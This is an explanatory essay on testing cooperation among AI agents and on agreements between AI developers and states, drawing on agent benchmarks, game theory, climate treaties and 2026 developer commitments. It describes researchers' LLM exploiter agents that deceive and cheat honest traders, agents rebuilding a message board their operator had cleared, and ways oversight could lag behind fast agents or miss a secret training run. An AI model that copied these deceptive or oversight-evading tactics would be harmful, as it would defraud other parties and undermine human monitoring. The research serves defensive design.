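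A designer who saw only the best score, 0.88, would miss an unequal result. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, so a few bad contracts may explain its low average.

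### Selection, step by step

The last column shows what happens when owners keep switching to whichever model earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more than average become more common.

A calculation with two strategies shows how this works. Suppose some agents play Tit-for-Tat in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma and the rest always defect. With δ at 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average. The average payoffs per round are:

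| | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 2 | 0.8 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1 |

If *x* is the share of Tit-for-Tat players, they earn 2*x* + 0.8(1 − *x*), or 0.8 + 1.2*x*. Defectors earn 1.4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 0.4*x*. Tit-for-Tat therefore earns more, and spreads, whenever *x* is above one quarter.

When the two types start in equal numbers, Tit-for-Tat earns 1.4 and defectors earn 1.2. At each step, Tewolde and colleagues multiply each type's share by *e*^(0.1 × payoff), then rescale the shares to add up to 1. Tit-for-Tat's share rises to 50.5% after one step and about 90% after 60. By step 1,000, where the researchers stop, almost no defectors remain. The average payoff has risen from 1.3 to 2 (from 0.3 to 1 on CoopEval's scale), although no agent has changed its behaviour.

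If only 20% of agents play Tit-for-Tat at the start, they earn 1.04 while defectors earn 1.08, and cooperation dies out. Without repetition, defectors earn 1 point more than cooperators in any mix, so cooperation always dies out. That is why CoopEval's baseline fell when GPT-4o lost share to models that defected more.

The scores near 1 are good news because they show that cooperation can survive when selfish owners choose among these models. But CoopEval started with equal shares of six models, and the calculation shows that a different starting mix can reverse the result. A designer should therefore repeat the test with exploiters in the majority.

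*Not a Monolith* (2026) tests strategies from four Chinese AI labs in populations of 12. Some populations start with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, and others start with eight aggressive agents and two of each other type. Replicator dynamics leaves out luck, which matters in groups this small, so the study uses a Moran process instead. At each step, an agent produces a copy of itself that replaces a randomly chosen member, and high earners are more likely to reproduce. This continues until one type remains. Aggressive agents that start with eight of the 12 places would win two-thirds of runs even if earnings had no effect, so only a share well above that shows that the arrangement rewards aggression.

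Selection also can't favour a type that is missing from the population. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments with two players of each of 12 types, including models from Google and OpenAI. In one tournament, win-stay, lose-shift grew from two players to six, and a strategy that never forgives a defection grew from two to five. Four types died out, while the AI models kept two players each. Another tournament added mutation, which brings in newcomers, whereas selection alone only reduces variety. An unforgiving strategy can do well under selection and still leave a group's cooperation vulnerable to a single mistake, so designers should test selection and errors together as well as separately.

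### Why equal remedies gave unequal results

CoopEval's theorem shows only that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each remedy. For repetition and reputation, δ must also be high enough, as it was here. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, and the theorem doesn't show that agents will reach full cooperation instead.

The remedies differ in how much an agent has to work out. Once everyone has accepted a well-written contract, cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do. When play is repeated, an agent has to predict how its partner will respond. When reputation is the remedy, it has to predict how strangers will judge its actions, including any refusal to help a defector. The models' written reasoning fits this account. In the reputation setting, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions and never mentioned reciprocity.

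The models also handled reputation in ways the theory can't explain. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They cooperated more when δ was lower, although a shorter future gives an agent less reason to protect its reputation. They did worse with more information about past partners, even though the theorem's strategy for reputation depends on that information. Written gossip worked well in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so the poor scores may partly reflect how CoopEval presented the records.

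Mediators scored lower than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. Once selection had removed the weaker models, mediators and contracts did equally well. The first column of results is therefore more relevant to an arrangement that anyone can join, and the last to one where owners can replace agents that perform badly.

CoopEval has important limits. Three repeats are too few to trust the result for any one combination of models, as the researchers acknowledge, so only the totals provide much evidence. All the models have since been superseded. The software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan perfectly. The models tried to earn points within the rules, and none set out to corrupt a vote, forge a record or disable the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues leave testing purpose-built agents, which would include attackers, to future work.

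### Exploiters and newcomers

Ng and Shen added exploiters to their market of 18 agents, all using DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could cheat by accepting another's goods and delivering nothing in return. After 50 rounds without exploiters, they added four agents that always cheated, then four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151. The figures below are the honest agents' average earnings.

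| Remedy | Rounds 1–50, no exploiters | Rounds 151–200, 16 exploiters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Dropping and choosing trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with escalating fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
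| Members pay to punish | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Four of the seven remedies left honest agents worse off than no remedy, which is why the baseline test comes first. Contracts were among the four, even though they were the best remedy in CoopEval. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without a remedy. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was twice the benefit of one unit of goods. Since the ranking of remedies changed from one setting to another, a designer can't choose a remedy just because it ranked first in a published benchmark.

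Ng and Shen then tried to defeat the mediator. They gave the exploiters language models and rewrote the exploiters' instructions six times. Under the most damaging version, exploiters mentioned real trades in private messages and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with attractive offers they never intended to honour. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among honest agents fell by 28.5%. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 13.3% less than against the simple cheats. Their earnings usually recovered within 10 to 20 rounds of new exploiters arriving.

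The researchers conclude that exploiters can weaken mediation but not defeat it. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they ran each version only once. Exploiters following the first set of instructions appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%, a larger change than the drop caused by the best attack. The researchers suggest that these exploiters gave others more chances to trade, but ordinary variation between runs could explain both changes. The exploiters also attacked only the agents' trust in one another, never the mediator, which the software controlled.

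Ng and Shen call a remedy robust if, under the strongest attack, honest agents earn more with it than without it. The comparison is essential because honest agents could earn something with the remedy and still earn more without it. But Ng and Shen never ran their strongest attack without the mediator, so they didn't fully apply their own test.

A newcomer test should include honest newcomers as well as exploiters. Earnings with the mediator rose as exploiters arrived, but that may be because the existing agents were learning to trade. There was no 200-round run without exploiters for comparison. Adding honest agents on the same schedule would separate the effect of a larger market from that of cheating. It would also show whether the defences against exploiters keep honest newcomers out.

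### Errors and missing enforcers

*Not a Monolith* tests errors by reversing each player's chosen action 10% of the time. If this happened in the pool, all five intended payments would go through in only 59% of rounds, and a rule that reacts to any missing payment would take effect in the other 41%. Even if each agent missed only one payment in 100, somebody would miss one about every 20 rounds. An arrangement that took 30 rounds to recover would then spend most of its time broken. Lost messages need a separate test, because a member that pays may look exactly like an exploiter if its receipt goes missing.

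A designer can test whether cooperation depends on an enforcer by switching the enforcer off without warning and later switching it back on. In Ng and Shen's market, agents sent 58% of trades through the mediator and made the rest directly, with no defections. The researchers think the option of using the mediator deterred cheating even in direct trades. But honest agents may also have been trading directly only with partners they already trusted. Removing the mediator partway through would help tell these explanations apart, but the researchers didn't try it.

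The designer has to compare how quickly cooperation collapses once the enforcer is gone with how long it takes to appoint a replacement. Five agents could empty a simulated lake in a month, so a two-month wait for a new enforcer would be a reason not to deploy. The designer should also test whether cooperation returns when the enforcer is switched back on, because it may not. Parents at the Israeli day-care centres kept arriving late after the fines that had changed their habits ended.

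### Whether games are the right test

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments are unlikely to help, since models may recognise the game or be too weak to exploit anyone. More realistic games may not solve the problem, because a complicated setting makes it harder to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

The Foundation would instead test separate properties of agents. It lists 27, including whether an agent keeps a commitment once doing so harms its own interests, how well it judges whom to trust, and whether it values others' losses. Researchers would measure how each property affects groups, and then how strongly a particular agent has it. They could test one property with many different tasks, some of which would be hard to recognise as tests.

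If an agent keeps withholding despite a fine of 7 units, it may have misunderstood the rules or it may want the others to lose. The pool's organiser might not be able to tell which by watching the pool alone, but could find out with a separate test for spite, and would then know whether to explain the fine better or raise it.

But a group can fail even when each member passes, as Anderson warns. The Foundation concedes that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another, and that leaving out an important property could make earlier results obsolete. It therefore still considers simulations useful for checking whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted.

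CoopEval also answers part of the criticism. It hides the names of the games and compares remedies on the same models, so a model's general tendency to cooperate can't by itself explain why one remedy beats another. Recognizing a game could still affect the results, and the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because they had seen it so often. The Foundation's objection is strongest against claims that a particular model is cooperative. Designers can use property tests to decide which agents to admit, but they should base the decision to deploy on tests of the real rules with the agents that will use them.

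### What to watch after deployment

A test covers only the agents, rules and stakes that the designer included. A new model version, a change in who can join or higher stakes is a reason to repeat it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* found that successive model versions didn't change steadily in one direction, so an upgraded model may fail a test that an earlier version passed.

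The faster agents interact, the more an exploiter can gain before a person notices. Anthropic warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. If the pool runs one round a minute and a person reviews it weekly, an exploiter can withhold 10,080 times before anyone looks, gaining 60,480 units. Software should therefore track each member's earnings continuously and alert a person when one member keeps gaining while the others lose.

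Anderson also warns that many agents could suddenly change at once if they share a codebase or visit the same website and encounter something there that alters their behaviour. An alarm that checks each agent separately may miss this if every change is small, so the operator should also count how many agents change in the same hour. A problem may also return after it disappears. OpenAI cleared its agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

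The operator needs the power to pause the arrangement, but an exploiter may try to trigger a pause. In the pool, each cooperating member loses 10 units for every round without contributions. It would be safer for an alarm to first freeze only the suspicious accounts and any transaction too large to reverse, with a person confirming any wider shutdown. The operator should include false alarms in later tests, because an attacker that can't profit from the arrangement may still be able to stop it.

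## Applying the steps to agreements between AI developers and between states

States have no operator above them that can freeze an account or collect a fine, and AI developers in rival countries have no such operator in common. Agreements between them therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The four design steps still apply, but the members have to supply the remedy themselves.

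### An agreement that three of five agents will keep

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled how much such agreements can achieve. The five-agent pool is a simple version of the problem. Suppose some agents agree to contribute as long as each ends up with more than the 10 units it gets when nobody contributes, while the others always withhold.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What a member gets by leaving |
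|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 10, because the other member stops |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 10, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 22, because the other three continue |
| 5 | 20 | – | 26, because the other four continue |

Only the agreement with three members lasts. A member that left would lose 2 units, and an outsider that joined would get 16 instead of 22. Together the five agents earn 80 units, compared with 50 if nobody contributes and 100 if everyone does.

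Larger agreements fail because their members can't credibly threaten to stop. Four members could warn that they will all withhold if anyone leaves, but once one has left, the other three get 12 by continuing and only 10 by stopping. A contract that lapses unless all five sign has the same weakness, since four agents could write a new one without the fifth and get 16 each. Barrett's second model is a repeated game that excludes threats the members would later agree to drop.

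The problem gets worse with more agents. A cut in one country's emissions helps every country, however many there are, so suppose each contribution gives 4 units to every agent in a group of twenty. The stable agreement still has three members, who get 12 each, while the 17 outsiders get 22 each. If all twenty contributed, each would get 80. The agreement achieves 15% of the possible gain, compared with 60% in the group of five. Barrett (1994) likewise concluded that agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

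*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) found that stable climate agreements in a simple model have only two or three members, however many countries there are. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and each pair would set a carbon price that reflects the damage to both partners. That price is twice what either country would choose alone but a fifth of the efficient level.

### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

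The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), an effective treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and do both while requiring substantial cuts; Kyoto did none of these.

The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Canada joined, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next cap needed its consent, so it could demand a looser one or refuse to join. Nordhaus, quoted in IIASA (2014), said countries gave up on Kyoto because "there were no penalties for dropping out."

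World Trade Organization rules let the injured party impose the penalty. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, because the United States had kept steel tariffs that the organization had ruled illegal. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in the banned chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. They never had to carry out this threat. It was credible because carrying it out would also have stopped production from moving to non-members. Rich members paid the costs of complying for poorer members, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

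In the pool, exclusion can complete a partial agreement. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, so that an outsider loses 2.5 units for each member and the members lose nothing. With three members, an outsider gets 14.5 units but would get 16 by joining. Once it joins, the last outsider gets 16 but would get 20 by joining. All five agents end up as members, so no one is refused trade. But three agents have to start together, because an outsider excluded by only two loses 5 units, less than the 6 it gains by withholding.

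The trade ban was not the only reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Barrett notes that replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, that the benefits included fewer deaths from skin cancer, and that the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. We can't tell from a comparison of two treaties how much each of these factors contributed.

Stronger enforcement can also lead members to weaken the commitments they enforce. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify. Almost every country joined the earlier climate convention and every member complied, but it required no cuts. High membership and perfect compliance can be a warning that members have promised only what they would have done anyway.

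### A club with a price for staying out

Nordhaus's climate club would apply Montreal's method to carbon. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price above a minimum, such as $25 per ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows what the United States would gain or lose, in billions of dollars a year, in one of his examples, where all other high-income countries have joined and the tariff is 4%.

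| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining without the tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion with it. Much of that gain comes from tariffs on countries still outside the club. This income would disappear if they joined, but the threat of paying the tariff would remain.

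In simulations with 15 regions, none joined without a tariff. A 3% tariff captured all the possible gains at a carbon price of $25, and a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't get every region to join. With medium tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower average price than a target of $50, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining.

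These results assume that nobody retaliates. Barrett warns that more severe penalties tend to be less credible, and that countries may start a trade war over a penalty they consider unfair. Nordhaus would change international trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. Changing the law requires the consent of some of the countries the tariff would hit, so the proposal partly depends on the cooperation it is meant to produce.

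### Whether AI developers face a social dilemma

A designer looking for the weak point of an agreement between AI developers has to know what a developer gains by being less careful than its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

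A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

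*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses full safety and there is no dilemma. If μ is smaller, teams cut precautions even though all would do better if none did. The chances of disaster below follow from the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible skill gap counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
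|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals, more enmity between them, and more information about the teams' capabilities all make disaster more likely here. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead.

The main criticism is that real developers sell to customers who want reliable products, rather than running a single race for one prize. A developer whose model misbehaves can lose business long before anyone wins. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant John Strand calls models going rogue "an actual business risk". In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly implied that the industry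 didn't need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns.

Commercial pressure rewards some caution, but probably not enough. A developer loses revenue when its failures drive customers away, but much of the harm from an attack on another company falls on that company. Similarly, each country in Nordhaus's model counts only the climate damage it suffers itself, so countries acting alone set carbon prices that average about 12% of the efficient level, much less than they would all prefer. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI developers, so we can't use the racing model to estimate how far their caution falls short.

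Three contributors to the pool produce something for everyone even if two agents withhold, whereas in the race model only the winner's precautions count, so three careful developers protect nobody if a careless fourth wins. When μ is 2, a team that takes every precaution wins only one race in eight against a rival that takes none. A partial agreement is therefore worth much less to AI developers than to countries cutting emissions, unless it includes every developer near the front of the race.

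### What developers promised in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to carry on. But at most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. If every developer adopted this rule, none would pause in a close race, when the racing model predicts the weakest precautions.

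An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. A letter can show developers how many people support a slowdown, but it doesn't change what any of them gains by racing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each leading company would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

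Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. Conditional offers have a worse record in climate policy. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it, and at Kyoto the European Union offered a 15% cut on similar terms. Other countries refused both. Accepting would have burdened them far more than evaluators burden an AI company, so Altman's reply is weak evidence that developers would match a burdensome limit on their progress.

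On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

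| Promise | What a defector gains | Who would notice | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy on pausing | Continued progress | Mainly Anthropic, which judges its own lead | Rivals lose a reason to pause |
| Embedded evaluators | Fewer delays, and risky practices stay private | The evaluators, if they have access to the right records | Critical reports, unless the company ends their access |
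| White House accord | Savings on audits and repairs | An auditor and a board committee that the company chooses | Bad publicity |
| Limits on the pace of progress (proposed) | A lead over developers that slowed down | Evaluators at member companies, but nobody at outsiders | The others speed up again |

The accord resembles the early climate convention in that competitors with very different views on slowing down could all sign it, but it has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. These promises are harder to break quietly because anyone can notice a missed deadline, but it is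 much harder to tell from outside whether an audit was thorough.

### Whether evaluators would catch a defector

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Under the terms reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR staff can see most of what Anthropic's own risk team sees, but not user data, legal matters or the design of the models. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can require it to remove only information in categories defined beforehand.

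The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has over it. Another security specialist quoted by Global Security Mag makes a similar point about staffing, noting that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

These are serious weaknesses, but an evaluator can be useful without the power to punish. Its job is to tell others when to respond, and if Anthropic expelled METR, that would itself be a warning. A company is more likely to reduce access gradually, so the contract should let evaluators make it public each time the company refuses to show them something.

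OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

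Evaluators should also publish as little as possible about progress, because in the racing model a leader can become less careful when it learns that a rival is close behind. They should still publish details of safety practices, since a leader has a reason to keep its safeguards when it knows that a rival is doing the same.

Detection has to be better here than in the repeated pool, where noticing 7% of defections was enough when δ was 0.9 because a defector lost many rounds of later cooperation. A developer that expects one secret training run to win the race outright has no later rounds to lose, so the others have to find out before the run ends. A promise not to release a dangerous model doesn't solve this, because a company could keep using the model to build the next one. Elon Musk's suggestion that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while research continued has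 this problem.

### What law would change

A law could penalise developers whether or not they had joined an agreement. In a June essay summarised in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe releases. A developer that skipped precautions would then risk losing the sales it was racing for. Amodei returned to legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among Amodei's principles a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors.

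Developers may need a law even to cooperate voluntarily. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", because an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks like a cartel. Customers would wait longer for better models, and patients might wait longer for treatments that AI helps to discover. In return, everyone would face less risk of a disaster. The agreement would also protect existing leaders from challengers. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat". Someone other than the leading developers should set the limit on the pace of improvement, and it should bind the most advanced companies first.

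Legislation looked uncertain at the end of 2026. The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected broad federal laws, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. Barrett's warning applies here too, since companies that expect real penalties will lobby for weaker standards.

### What states could offer one another

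No national law binds developers abroad. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. In the racing model, both reactions are signs of high enmity, which makes each side less careful.

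Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that China can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. This could preserve a lead, but it isn't a club in Nordhaus's sense, which gives outsiders a reason to join. Countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, for example, by joining the treaty. If the United States would restrict chips whatever China did, China would gain no access by slowing down or admitting inspectors. Offering to sell chips to states that accept inspection would give them a reason to join an agreement.

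The offer is weaker than a tariff in one way, because a country that leaves a chip club keeps the chips it has bought, while a country that leaves a climate club starts paying the tariff at once. Members could reduce this risk by selling chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection. They would also need to inspect one another, because China and the United States have little reason to trust each other's promises.

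Developers can test parts of such an agreement before states depend on it. A company could have a few employees set up a harmless training run that breaks its published rules, keep it out of the usual reports, and measure how long the evaluators take to find it. If the evaluators need three months and a real run takes two, they would find a real violation only after the run had finished. The companies could also rehearse their responses to a report that a rival broke the rules. If each would quietly speed up without asking the rival for an explanation, even a false report could restart the race.
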